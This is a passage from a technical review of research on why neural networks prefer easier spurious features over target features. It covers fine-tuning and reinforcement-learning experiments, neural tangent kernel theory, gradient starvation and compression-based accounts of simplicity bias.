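The GloVe model could learn the target feature in only eleven of the twenty pairs, while the four pretrained models could learn it in all twenty. In the other nine pairs, the GloVe model would fail to adopt the target even if it had no preference for the competitor. In an online summary of the paper, Lovering and colleagues correlate relative extractability with a model's average F-score, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A positive correlation here supports the hypothesis. It is 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT,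 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, but only 0.14 for the GloVe model, which needed a counter-evidence rate of 50% on most tasks regardless of extractability. The result for the pretrained models holds under both measures, but the GloVe model's −0.58 should carry little weight.

Lovering and colleagues conclude from these results that if pretraining has not made a feature easy enough to extract, fine-tuning on ordinary task data may never lead the model to use it. All four pretrained models could learn every target feature, but they still ignored some of them when an easier feature was present. This contradicts the usual assumption that fine-tuning lets a model learn whatever features a task requires.

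### What the counter-examples leave open

An F-score above 0.99 shows that a model no longer relies on the competing feature alone, but not quite that it has adopted the target feature. The target never occurred without the competitor in the training sets, so a model could fit every label by requiring both. In the agreement example, such a model would accept a sentence only if the verb agrees with its subject and the noun before the verb is singular. It would reject the grammatical sentence "The teachers of the lawyers sing".

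A model could learn a stricter rule that assigns the label 1 only when both the target and competing features are present. Adding counter-examples with only the competing feature cannot rule this out, because the rule labels all of them correctly. The language experiments could not detect it either, because Lovering and colleagues left sentences with only the target feature out of both the training and test sets. The switching point is therefore the amount of evidence a model needs before it stops treating the competing feature as sufficient for the label 1, though some models may still have treated it as necessary.

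Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, had already examined this problem on almost the same number task. Data augmentation here means adding counter-examples to a training set to correct a model's reliance on a superficial feature. They distinguish counter-examples that have only the competing feature from those that have only the target feature. The first kind is usually easy to produce. For the word-overlap rule, a template can generate any number of sentence pairs that share their words but differ in meaning. The second kind would be pairs in which one sentence implies the other without sharing its words, and people would probably have to write them.

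Each training set combined 200,000 ambiguous sequences with between 0 and 100,000 counter-examples of each kind. There were a hundred such combinations for each of four target features, and 1,191 networks were trained in total. The numbers in the test sequences never appeared in training, so a network could not pass by memorising particular pairs and had to learn what it means for two numbers to be equal.

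In a regression over all the networks, each kind of counter-example improved accuracy only on test sequences of the same kind. Competing-only examples improved accuracy on competing-only sequences (coefficient 0.37) but had no statistically significant effect on target-only ones (0.03). Target-only examples improved accuracy on target-only sequences (0.46) and slightly reduced it on competing-only ones (−0.14). When Jha and colleagues looked at the target features separately, both kinds of counter-example also improved accuracy on the other kind of sequence to some extent for the two intermediate targets, but the effect on the matching kind was roughly three to five times as large.

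The reduction comes from the first stage of augmentation. With up to about 2,000 target-only examples, or around 1% of the training data, accuracy rose in the two groups labeled 1 and stayed flat or fell in the two groups labeled 0. A network could produce this pattern without detecting the target by answering 1 more often, especially when no 2 was present. Accuracy rose in all four groups at once only with more examples, and this requires some use of the target. Testing only the group the new examples came from would have shown steady progress throughout.

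Competing-only examples led to a different outcome. For the two hardest targets, the networks never reached high accuracy on target-only sequences, though they reached perfect accuracy on the other three groups. Jha and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learned to answer 1 only when both the target feature and a 2 are present.

The effects of the two kinds of counter-example also depended on each other. For the hardest target, when the training set had no more than ten target-only examples, adding even 100,000 competing-only examples did not change accuracy on target-only sequences. When target-only examples made up around 1% of the data, adding competing-only ones could make performance worse. Jha and colleagues suspect that the network then has enough evidence to stop relying on the 2 but too little to learn the target, so it relies on other features that work only on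 the training set, such as particular pairs of neighbouring numbers.

These findings may help explain why augmentation worked so well when McCoy and colleagues used it to reduce BERT's reliance on word overlap. MNLI already contained many target-only examples, which show that overlap is not necessary for entailment, so the new pairs only had to show that it is not sufficient. The same augmentation would probably have worked less well on a dataset without such examples.

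The difficulty of the target feature mattered here too. When the target was the presence of a 1, the network based its answers on it even with 10,000 sequences containing both features for every sequence containing only the competing feature. When the target was a pair of equal neighbours, even a one-to-one ratio was not enough. The network stopped relying on the competing feature, the presence of a 2, but made little use of the target unless the training set also contained very many target-only examples.

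Equal neighbours were the hardest of the four targets in this experiment, at about 250,000 bits, while the match between first and last numbers took only 120,000. In the later experiments of Lovering and colleagues the order was reversed, with equal neighbours at 242,000 bits and the first-last match at 398,000. The two papers used similar networks and nearly the same data, but different activation functions and different examples for measuring description length. Each paper reports the feature with the longest description as the case in which the network failed. This is modest support for the hypothesis, since the failures seem to follow the measured difficulty even when the harder feature differs between two similar set-ups. The reversal also shows that a feature's difficulty on one network does not reliably predict its difficulty on another.

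Jha and colleagues always started with 200,000 sequences, so they could not tell whether the early harm depends on the number of counter-examples or on their share of the training set. The difference would matter to someone who plans to add 2,000 counter-examples to a set of ten million.

### Learning from a reward

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model the correct label for each example. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a text and receives a score, and training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. A score guides learning much less directly than a label, so the same balance between extractability and evidence might not hold. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and proximal policy optimisation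 (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much the model changes in each update.

The model received the first sixteen tokens (words or parts of words) of a film review, to which Cruz and colleagues had added the features, usually as a short prefix. It then wrote 48 more tokens. If the target feature was present in the prompt, the model was supposed to continue in a positive tone, and otherwise in a negative one. A second language model, trained to classify sentiment, scored the result. With a prompt *x*, a continuation *y* and a positivity score *M*, the reward was

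$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} M(x+y) & \text{if the target is present in } x \\ -M(x+y) & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

where *x* + *y* is the whole text. Cruz and colleagues rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1. A model that relied on the competing feature would write a positive continuation for a prompt with only that feature and receive a low reward.

The six tasks have relative extractability between 0.19 and 5.64. The last column gives the counter-evidence rate at which the model began to earn a high reward on competing-only prompts.

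| Target feature | Competing feature | Relative extractability | Counter-evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces in the first eleven tokens | Prompt begins with "-" | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten at the start | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" in the opening | The opening begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| "$" in the prefix, after any "#" | "#" in the prefix | 1.33 | None |
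| "$" in the prefix, before any "#" | "#" in the prefix | 1.58 | None |
| Prompt begins with "-" | Even number of spaces in the first eleven tokens | 5.64 | None |

The first and last tasks use the same two features with their roles swapped. A hyphen at the start is easy to detect, but whether the number of spaces is odd or even is nearly impossible to detect, so the same model on almost the same prompts went from needing no counter-evidence to needing 50%. This comparison is more informative than the others because hardly anything else changes.

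The order of the six tasks fits the hypothesis perfectly, but few of the tasks are clearly separated. Three tie because they needed no counter-evidence. The "film" task and the rating task have ratios of 0.65 and 0.57, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 over repeated measurements, so their order could easily be reversed.

In the easiest task, where the target was the hyphen, the model earned a high reward on target-only prompts without any counter-evidence. In the rating task, its reward on these prompts rose as counter-evidence increased, but in most of the other tasks it didn't. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned separate responses to the three kinds of prompt it saw in training, and so had no rule for target-only prompts. They think the rating task may have been an exception because both of its features are particular tokens in particular places. Similarly,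 in the work on number sequences, competing-only examples often failed to teach a network what to do with the target alone.

In the hardest task, the model's reward dropped sharply at high counter-evidence rates on prompts with both features, where the correct continuation is positive. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to write negative continuations for every prompt. At a rate of 50%, only a quarter of the training prompts contain the target, so this policy is correct on the other three quarters. It also earns a high reward on competing-only prompts, where the correct continuation is negative. The 50% in the table is therefore probably not a switching point in the usual sense. The model seems to have stopped using the competing feature without adopting the target, and possibly no amount of this evidence would have made it do so.

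Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which the model failed to earn a high reward on prompts with neither feature, taking this as a sign that training had not converged. They defend this by arguing that developers normally keep only models that improve on the pretrained one. But prompts with neither feature call for negative continuations, so the filter removes a model that is always positive and keeps one that is always negative. The remaining runs may overstate how well reinforcement learning handles competing-only prompts, particularly in the harder tasks.

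Two variations gave similar results. One replaced sentiment with toxicity in four tasks, with ratios from 0.29 to 3.42, and the other used a larger version of GPT-2 on the sentiment tasks. In both, when fine-tuning included no counter-evidence, the average reward on prompts where the features conflict rose with relative extractability. Cruz and colleagues lacked the hardware to measure description lengths in the larger model, so they used those of the smaller one. The larger model's result is therefore weaker evidence, because the features that are easy to extract may differ between the two models.

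They also adapted the four number features of Lovering and colleagues. A small transformer without pretraining read ten digits and wrote five more, which had to increase if the target feature was present and decrease if it was absent. With only ten possible digits instead of 50,000 numbers, the features were much closer in difficulty, and the ratio for matching first and last digits was 0.29 instead of 0.001. The results followed the expected order. At a counter-evidence rate of 10%, the model earned more than 90% of the possible reward when the target was as easy as the competitor, but it did not earn a high reward when the target was matching first and last digits.

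The supervised LSTM, with an equally easy target, made no errors at a counter-evidence rate of 0.1%. The two experiments differ in network, vocabulary and standard of success, so the gap between 0.1% and 10% does not measure how much more counter-evidence a network needs when it learns from a reward. The gap does show that relative extractability alone does not determine how much counter-evidence a network needs. In both experiments, a target with a ratio near 1 was easier to teach than the other targets in the same experiment, but the rate needed also depended on the rest of the training setup.

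## Why nonlinear networks favour the easier feature

In the fine-tuning experiments, pretraining had largely determined how easy each feature was to extract, so the researchers could only measure it. To find out why training favours the easier feature, researchers need to vary a feature's ease without changing how well it predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues do this by generating data with two features and setting each feature's predictivity and availability (ease of use) separately.

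### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Each example has a label, −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, one for each feature. Each number follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance 1. Its mean is μ when the label is +1 and −μ when the label is −1. The best guess from one feature alone is therefore the sign of its number, and the feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that this guess is right. The mean that gives a chosen predictivity is

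$$\mu = \sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(2\rho - 1)$$

where erf is the error function, which is used to compute areas under the bell curve. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a mean of 1.28, and a predictivity of 0.7 requires 0.52.

Hermann and colleagues build the network's input from the two numbers by multiplying each one by an amplification factor, placing it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and adding the two results. Amplification makes a feature larger without changing its predictivity. It represents features with a wide range of values as well as features repeated many times in an input.

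They also change availability by nesting, which means passing a feature through a series of random network layers, each with a tanh activation (an S-shaped function), before adding it to the input. Each added layer makes the transformation that the trained network has to undo more complicated.

Nesting is close to what the fine-tuning studies call extractability, but amplification is not. With enough training, a linear probe could recover a weak feature from these inputs as accurately as an amplified one. Amplification would probably still shorten a feature's description length, because gradient descent learns a larger signal in fewer steps, but Hermann and colleagues do not measure this.

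### Reliance and shortcut bias

The test set has 900 points on a grid that covers combinations of the two hidden numbers, including those where the features call for different labels. Hermann and colleagues score a classifier's reliance on the competing feature as

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_{i} \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_i^{\text{comp}})\right| - \left|\sum_{i} \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_i^{\text{target}})\right|\right)$$

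where *n* is the number of test points, *ŷ* is the classifier's answer, and the two *z* are the hidden numbers. If the answers are coded as 0 and 1, a classifier that follows only the competing feature scores 1, one that follows only the target scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

The competing feature carries information about the label, so some reliance on it is justified. Shortcut bias is therefore the network's reliance on that feature minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. For these data, the optimal classifier has a straight boundary, which linear discriminant analysis can find.

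Suppose the target has a predictivity of 0.9 and the competing feature 0.85, with a correlation of 0.6 between them within each class, as in the experiments. The optimal classifier then gives the competing feature about 0.4 times the weight of the target, and its reliance is about −0.67. It gets 90.7% of examples right, compared with 90% for the target alone, so using the competing feature adds little accuracy.

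One example network in the paper had a shortcut bias of 0.53, which does not mean that it preferred the competing feature. If the example uses the setting of the later experiments, with these two predictivities and a competing feature amplified 64 times as much as the target, the network's reliance was about −0.14, so it used the two features almost equally. A straight boundary with that reliance would still classify about 90.2% of ordinary examples correctly, so an ordinary test would barely reveal the bias.

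### What increases the bias

The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units with ReLU activation, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Hermann and colleagues trained it on 3,200 examples with a squared-error loss and averaged most results over ten runs.

| What they varied | Other settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification of the competing feature | Both predictivities 0.9 | The network prefers the amplified feature |
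| Amplification and predictivity of the competing feature | Target predictivity 0.9 | With enough amplification, the network can prefer the less predictive feature |
| Number of layers | Amplification ratio 64, predictivities 0.85 and 0.9 | Bias grows with depth |
| Activation function | Two layers, amplification ratio 32, both predictivities 0.9 | ReLU and tanh networks are more biased than linear ones |
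| Nesting of the target | Equal amplification, three runs | The network is biased towards the less nested feature |

The first two results also held when the correlation between the features was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, and an image version of the task gave similar results. Linear networks have layers but no activation function, so they can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. They were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

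Lovering and colleagues could only correlate extractability with which feature a model used. In this study, the experimenters change availability while keeping the labels and the network the same, so the change must have caused the difference in reliance. The causal claim covers only the two kinds of change they made, both artificial.

### The neural tangent kernel

To explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks, Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. Suppose a training step changes a network's weights slightly to raise its output on one input. The same change also shifts its output on every other input. For small steps, the shift on input *x′* caused by training on input *x* is proportional to

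$$k(x, x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x), \nabla_\theta f(x') \rangle$$

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output on *x*, and the brackets multiply two such lists entry by entry and add up the products. The kernel measures how much learning about one input carries over to another.

The kernel changes during training in an ordinary network but stays fixed in an infinitely wide one. Because the kernel is fixed, the outcome of training can be calculated from the kernel and the data using kernel regression.

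That calculation breaks the task into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, each of which assigns a value to every input. The network learns each pattern at a speed that depends on a number called its eigenvalue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives the formula for a squared-error loss. After training time *t* at learning rate η, a pattern with eigenvalue λ still has a fraction $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of its initial error. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the slower one still has 63% of its initial error when the faster one is down to 1%.

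For a linear network, the kernel is simply the product ⟨x, x′⟩. For a ReLU network with two layers, Hermann and colleagues use

$$k(x, x') = \|x\|\,\|x'\|\,h(u), \qquad h(u) = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(u(\pi - \arccos u) + \sqrt{1-u^2}\right)$$

where *u* is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. Amplification changes these angles. Take two inputs that agree on one feature and disagree on the other, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). They are at a right angle to each other. Amplifying the first feature 64 times reduces the angle to 1.8 degrees, so whatever the network learns about one input carries over almost completely to the other.

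Amplifying a feature changes the linear kernel in a similar way, but it need not affect the final predictions. A linear network only has to fit the weights of the two features, and plentiful data determine both. If a feature doubles in size, its best weight halves and the predictions stay the same. A nonlinear network can fit the same training data in many ways, so its predictions far from the data depend more on how similar the inputs are under the kernel.

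### What the theorems show

Hermann and colleagues prove their theorems for data with almost no spread. Every example labelled +1 lies at nearly the same point, (*a*₁μ₁, *a*₂μ₂), where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the amplification factors, and the examples labelled −1 lie at nearly the opposite point. The researchers solve for the trained network, then rescale one feature slightly and measure how well the new predictions align with the old ones. A network is sensitive to a feature if rescaling that feature disturbs this alignment, and it has an availability bias if it is more sensitive to the more amplified feature.

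With a linear kernel, training can learn only one pattern from these data. Rescaling a feature only multiplies the predictions by a positive number, which does not change the alignment measure. The sensitivity to both features is therefore zero, so by the theorem a linear network has no availability bias.

The ReLU kernel has two patterns, and rescaling changes their proportions. The measured sensitivities, written ζ₁ and ζ₂, first differ in the ninth derivative of the alignment:

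$$|\zeta_1| - |\zeta_2| = \frac{5670\,(a_1 a_2 \mu_1 \mu_2)^8}{\|A\mu\|^{18}}\left(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2\right)$$

Here ‖*A*μ‖ is the distance of either point from the origin. Everything in front of the last bracket is positive, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and mean. The direction of the availability bias is the sign of

$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2)$$

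A positive sign means a bias towards the more amplified feature, and a negative sign means a bias towards the less amplified one. If both features are equally predictive, the sign is positive whenever their amplification differs.

Suppose the target has a predictivity of 0.9 and the competing feature 0.7, so their means are 1.28 and 0.52. The target's amplification stays at 1.

| Amplification of the competing feature | Target's product | Competing feature's product | Network is more sensitive to |
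|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.52 | Target |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.05 | Target |
| 2.44 | 1.28 | 1.28 | Neither |
| 4 | 1.28 | 2.10 | Competing feature |

The less reliable feature prevails once its amplification is about 2.4 times the target's. If its predictivity were 0.85 instead of 0.7, 1.24 times would be enough.

### Limits of the theorems

The theorems cover only two-layer networks, so they can't explain why the bias grew with depth. To solve the ReLU case, Hermann and colleagues replaced the function *h* with a quadratic approximation, which gives 0.27 instead of 0.32 for two inputs at a right angle. They checked the approximation in a simulation with 50 training examples, and the exact kernel showed the same trend in the sign of the bias.

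The need for a ninth derivative suggests that the measured effect is small. By the paper's formulas, doubling the scale of one of two equally strong features lowers the alignment from 1 by about two parts in ten million. The ninth order results from the approximation. With the exact kernel, the same calculation separates the features at the seventh derivative, with the same sign, and the alignment drops by about seven parts in a million. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias but almost no information about its size.

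More seriously, the assumption of almost no spread undermines the link to predictivity. A mean of 0.52 corresponds to a predictivity of 0.7 only if the variance is 1. As the variance approaches zero, both features become perfect predictors of the label, and the network's input depends only on the products *a*₁μ₁ and *a*₂μ₂. A feature with twice the mean is then indistinguishable from one with twice the amplification. The simulation has the same problem, since it used a standard deviation of 0.01 and means of at least 0.1. The 2.4 in the worked case is best read as a rule about how far apart the two classes lie along each feature, and a network trained on noisy data may switch at a different value.

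The alignment measure also leaves out inputs where the features conflict, because it averages over the training data, which in this limit consist of two points where the features agree. When the features disagree, the linear network's output is proportional to *a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂², the same expression that determines which feature is more influential in the ReLU network. In the worked case with an amplification of 4, the linear network would output −0.46 where the target is +1. It would therefore follow the competing feature, so it also has an availability bias when tested on conflicting inputs.

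The linear networks in the experiments were nearly unbiased for a different reason. Their training data varied enough to determine the weight of each feature, which two points cannot do. The experiments are therefore better evidence that linear networks are unbiased than the theorem is.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim and colleagues argue that linear networks already favour competing features. In their model, the training data form clusters. Most examples belong to large clusters, where the competing feature agrees with the label, and the rest belong to small clusters, where it disagrees. The eigenfunctions of a linear network are directions in the input space. Those that point towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

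They then calculate how much weight each direction has when training ends. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight for cluster *k* is

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \|\mu_k\|}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2 + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2}$$

where π is a cluster's share of the examples, μ its centre and σ² its variance. Consider two clusters that hold 90% and 10% of the data, each with its centre at distance 1 from the origin. If the average variance is 0.1, their weights are 0.9 and 0.5. If it is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, and with no variance at all, both are 1. The preference for the larger cluster survives training only because the data have some spread.

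Lim and colleagues call the small-variance assumption in Hermann and colleagues' theorems "somewhat risky". In their test with a two-layer ReLU network and four clusters, changing the cluster sizes moved the decision boundary when the variances were large, but not when the variances were very small.

The two papers seem to disagree about linear networks because they measure different things. Lim and colleagues' formula gives the weights that minimise squared error on the training data. A larger cluster gets more weight because more examples support it, which in Hermann and colleagues' terms is an effect of predictivity. Hermann and colleagues' shortcut bias subtracts the reliance an optimal classifier would have. On data like theirs, with two equally common classes of the same shape, the least-squares solution has the same boundary as that classifier. A fully trained linear network can therefore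 rely heavily on a competing feature and still have a shortcut bias of zero.

Hermann and colleagues' theorems describe the end of training, where the eigenvalues no longer matter. Earlier in training, amplification affects linear networks as well. Making a feature 64 times larger multiplies the corresponding eigenvalue by about 4,096, so a linear network that stops training early could have learned little besides the amplified feature.

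The word "availability" has a different meaning in each paper, too. For Hermann and colleagues it covers the properties of the data that they manipulate. Lim and colleagues compute it from a trained network, as the alignment between a feature's labels **g** and the kernel *K* over a set of examples:

$$A(K, \mathbf{g}) = \frac{\mathbf{g}^\top K \mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{g}\|^2\,\|K\|_F}$$

A feature's availability is high if the feature lies mostly along patterns with large eigenvalues. In a pretrained image network, competing labels had higher availability than the true labels on two sets of photographs. But Lim and colleagues chose those competing labels by looking at what the network predicted on test images, so it is not surprising that they fit the network's kernel. Their test with handwritten digits is more convincing. They put a patch in the corner of most images of one class, varied its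 size from 1 to 49 pixels, and found that larger patches had higher availability.

A large eigenvalue does not guarantee a large influence after training. A feature with a more distant cluster centre has a larger eigenvalue but may end up with a smaller weight, since a larger signal needs less weight to produce the same output.

### How one feature can starve another of gradient

Older work explains the preference by how learning one feature changes the training signal. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, modelled data in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. The frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rare one, so the network learns the rare one more slowly. They named this effect gradient starvation.

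For a label *y* of ±1 and an output *f*, the log-loss (also called cross-entropy) is log(1 + e^(−*yf*)). The size of its gradient with respect to *f* is 1/(1 + e^(*yf*)). This is 0.5 before training, when the output is 0, and 0.007 once an easy feature has brought *yf* to 5. The example still contains the harder feature, but it now contributes about 75 times less to learning that feature.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this preference with a two-layer ReLU network of 500 hidden units that classifies points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the two classes, and the network uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly makes the classes separable by a straight line, and the network then uses only the horizontal coordinate. It still does not learn a curved boundary with longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different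 optimiser or a different architecture.

The same formula explains why a small share of counter-examples can supply most of the gradient. If the easy feature gives the wrong answer on an example, so that *yf* is −5, the pull is 0.993, about 150 times that of an example where it gives the right answer. However, the network could memorise these counter-examples instead of learning the target from them.

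Starvation should be strongest in an ambiguous training set, where the easy feature leaves no errors to correct. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this case and found what they call extreme simplicity bias. They trained networks on data in which several features each predicted every label, but one was simpler than the rest. To see which features a network used, they randomised some of them in the test data and measured how well it separated the classes by AUC (1 is perfect separation, and about 0.5 is guessing).

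Randomising all the complex features left the score at 1.00, while randomising the simplest one lowered it to about 0.5. The networks' answers therefore depended only on the simplest feature, although they could have used every feature. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks behaved this way on artificial data, as did standard image networks on combined images from two well-known datasets.

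Such an absolute preference is unlikely when the simple feature is less reliable. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, the competing feature was wrong for at least 10% of examples, so some training signal always remained. The example network's bias of 0.53 is compatible with using both features. Hermann and Lampinen also found that networks shifted from an easy feature to a harder one that agreed with the label more often.

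"Simplest" is also hard to define outside artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies used partly synthetic images because a feature had no general and rigorous definition. They offer a definition for networks with one hidden layer and establish simplicity bias in those networks.

Starvation cannot be the whole explanation. To prevent starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues penalise large outputs, so that an easy feature cannot keep increasing an example's output until that example's gradient vanishes. Lim and colleagues found that in linear networks, the solution approaches the one for squared error as this penalty grows. Larger clusters still have more weight in that solution, so controlling the outputs does not remove the competing feature's influence.

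### What training noise might change

A network with a fixed kernel cannot change which features it represents during training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* tries to describe such changes. It treats each training example as a player with two strategies. The example's gradient can mainly train either a part of the network that detects the target feature or a part that detects the competing feature. The example's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs spread to more examples.

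The paper proves that the population ends up with the competing strategy if every update uses the whole training set, but with the target strategy if updates use small random batches, provided the training set is large enough and certain conditions on the two parts of the network hold. Roughly, a few examples that follow the target strategy have little effect on an average over all the data, but chance sometimes puts several of them in the same small batch, where they reinforce one another.

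Neither kernel account offers this possible reason for a network to abandon the feature it learned first. The paper agrees with Lim and colleagues that, early in training, networks learn the directions in which the data vary most. In its coloured digits, where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, colour accounts for 25% of the variance between images and the digit class for 17%. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias towards colour. This also fits Lim and colleagues' formula, in which a larger variance favours the larger cluster.

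The evidence for the effect of batch size is weaker. When each update used the whole training set, the network's gradients at the end of training still separated the images by colour, whereas with batches of 128 they separated the images by digit class. Test accuracy was 97.1% with the whole set and 98.1% with small batches, but the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so colour still predicted the label well. A test on images whose colour and digit pointed to different labels would have been more informative.

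The theorems also assume that separate parts of the network handle the two features. To support this, the paper reports an experiment that retrained the last layer of a small network once for each feature, with a penalty that favours using few units. Three of the 32 units were used for the digit class and a different one for colour. However, the penalty itself encourages such a result, since it removes units that carry information already present elsewhere.

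Small batches do not always remove the bias. Hermann and colleagues trained their standard network on batches of 64 examples, and it still relied more on the amplified feature.

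## How the amount of training data changes the choice

Most of the experiments so far kept the training set at one size, such as 2,000 sentences or 3,200 points, and varied the features or the share of counter-examples. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that the size also affects which feature a network adopts. A network may adopt the simple feature in a small training set and the complex one in a larger set, even if each feature agrees with the label equally often in both.

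### Paying for a rule

Their argument starts from a different code than the prequential one, in which Bob trains his own classifier as the labels arrive. Here Alice first sends Bob a rule for predicting the labels, and then the extra bits he needs to recover the labels from the rule's predictions. For a rule *p* and *N* labels, the expected total is

$$C(p) = L(p) + N\,(h + d_p)$$

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits that describe the rule, *h* is the uncertainty about each label that no rule can remove, and *d*ₚ is the number of excess bits per label that this rule costs because it predicts imperfectly. Alice pays the first term once, while the second grows with every label. Marty and colleagues assume that a trained network behaves like a learner that picks the rule with the lowest total.

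Suppose a simple rule *s* competes with a complex rule *c* that predicts better. Since *h* is the same for both, the complex rule is cheaper overall when *L*(*c*) + *N d*_c is less than *L*(*s*) + *N d*_s, which gives

$$N > \frac{L(c) - L(s)}{d_s - d_c}$$

Suppose the complex rule takes 3,000 more bits to describe than the simple rule but saves 0.1 bit per label. The total description lengths are then equal at 30,000 labels. With 10,000 labels, the complex rule saves only 1,000 bits, so the simple rule's total is 2,000 bits shorter. With 50,000 labels, the complex rule saves 5,000 bits, so its total is 2,000 bits shorter.

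A perfect rule saves 0.1 bit per label compared with a rule that is wrong on about 1.3% of labels. The next table keeps the invented 3,000 bits and varies the simple rule's error rate. It assumes that the complex rule is always right and that the simple rule is wrong equally often whichever label it predicts.

| Labels the simple rule gets wrong | Bits saved per label by the complex rule | Labels at the crossover | Exceptions among them |
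|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 | 3,700 | 920 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 10,500 | 520 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 37,100 | 370 |
| None | 0 | No crossover | 0 |

In an ambiguous training set, where neither rule makes an error, the complex rule's added complexity is never offset by fewer errors, however much data there is. Otherwise, the choice depends more on the number of exceptions than on their share of the data. Between the first row and the third, the share falls by a factor of 25 but the number by a factor of only 2.5. Jha and colleagues had left this question open in their work on counter-examples.

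The simple rule wastes about as many bits as it would take to list its exceptions. Keeping the simple rule and memorising the exceptions therefore gives the shorter description until the list becomes longer than the complex rule.

The formula depends on the difference between the two description lengths. This difference predicted Lovering and colleagues' switching points about as well as the ratio did. The formula also implies that those switching points would have been lower with more than 2,000 sentences, but Lovering and colleagues did not test this.

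*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) derives a similar reversal from singular learning theory, which relates a network's complexity to the shape of its loss around a solution. With little data, a simpler solution with higher loss can have a shorter code than a more complex solution with lower loss. Adding data can suddenly reverse that order.

### A window between two crossovers

More data does not always favour the feature the experimenter wants. Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs from several sites. Water in the background is a simple cue that is often right. The bird's shape is harder to learn, but it works everywhere. A third rule also uses small details of the scene to identify the site, and then applies what the network has learned about that site. This rule predicts the training labels best, so more data may favour it, even though it may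 fail at a new site.

Marty and colleagues describe two crossovers in such data. At the first, there is enough data to justify the complexity of the shape rule, and the network switches to it from the shortcut. At the second, there is enough data to justify the complexity of the site rule, and the network switches to that. Between the two crossovers, the network uses the shape rule, which carries over to new sites. They conclude that limiting the training data can protect a network from complex, unreliable cues.

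There may be no amount of data at which the learner chooses the shape rule. In the invented case, suppose the shape rule takes 3,000 more bits to encode than the background rule, and the site rule saves a further 0.1 bit per label over the shape rule. If the site rule takes 20,000 more bits to encode than the shape rule, the learner chooses the shape rule between 30,000 and 200,000 labels. If it takes only 1,000 more, the learner switches directly from the background rule to the site rule at 20,000 labels.

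### Coloured digits with watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues used EMNIST, a public collection of 280,000 images of handwritten digits. The network must decide whether a digit is 5 or more. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In one, digits labelled 0 are green and digits labelled 1 are red, and in the other the colours are reversed. Some images also have a watermark in their last column of pixels, a random 32-bit pattern from a bank specific to the image's environment.

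A watermark identifies the environment, which together with the colour determines the label. The watermark alone carries no information about the label. Because the patterns are random, a network can use them only by memorising which environment each one belongs to.

| | First crossover | Second crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in each environment | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
| Colour alone predicts the label | 75% of the time | 50% of the time |
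| Digit shape predicts the label | Always | 85% of the time |
| Watermark and colour together | No watermark | Always, after memorising 100 patterns |

To estimate the cost of a rule, they shuffled every feature except one and trained networks on growing amounts of this data. The cost is the loss that these networks incur on new examples in excess of what the final network would incur:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

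Here *p*ᵢ is the network trained on the first *i* − 1 examples, and *p*_N is the final network. This quantity is the prequential description length minus the bits still needed after learning. In the earlier invented example about the word "dog", the two features took 136 and 600 bits over 1,600 labels. If the final loss equals the rate in the last block, the rules themselves account for 120 and 520 of those bits.

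The method also covers half-learned rules, such as one that recognises only the rough outlines of digits. Cutting the learning curve off early gives a rule that has a shorter description but predicts less well. For each size of training set, the theory predicts that a network will use the feature whose rule, fully or half-learned, gives the shortest total description of the rule and the data together.

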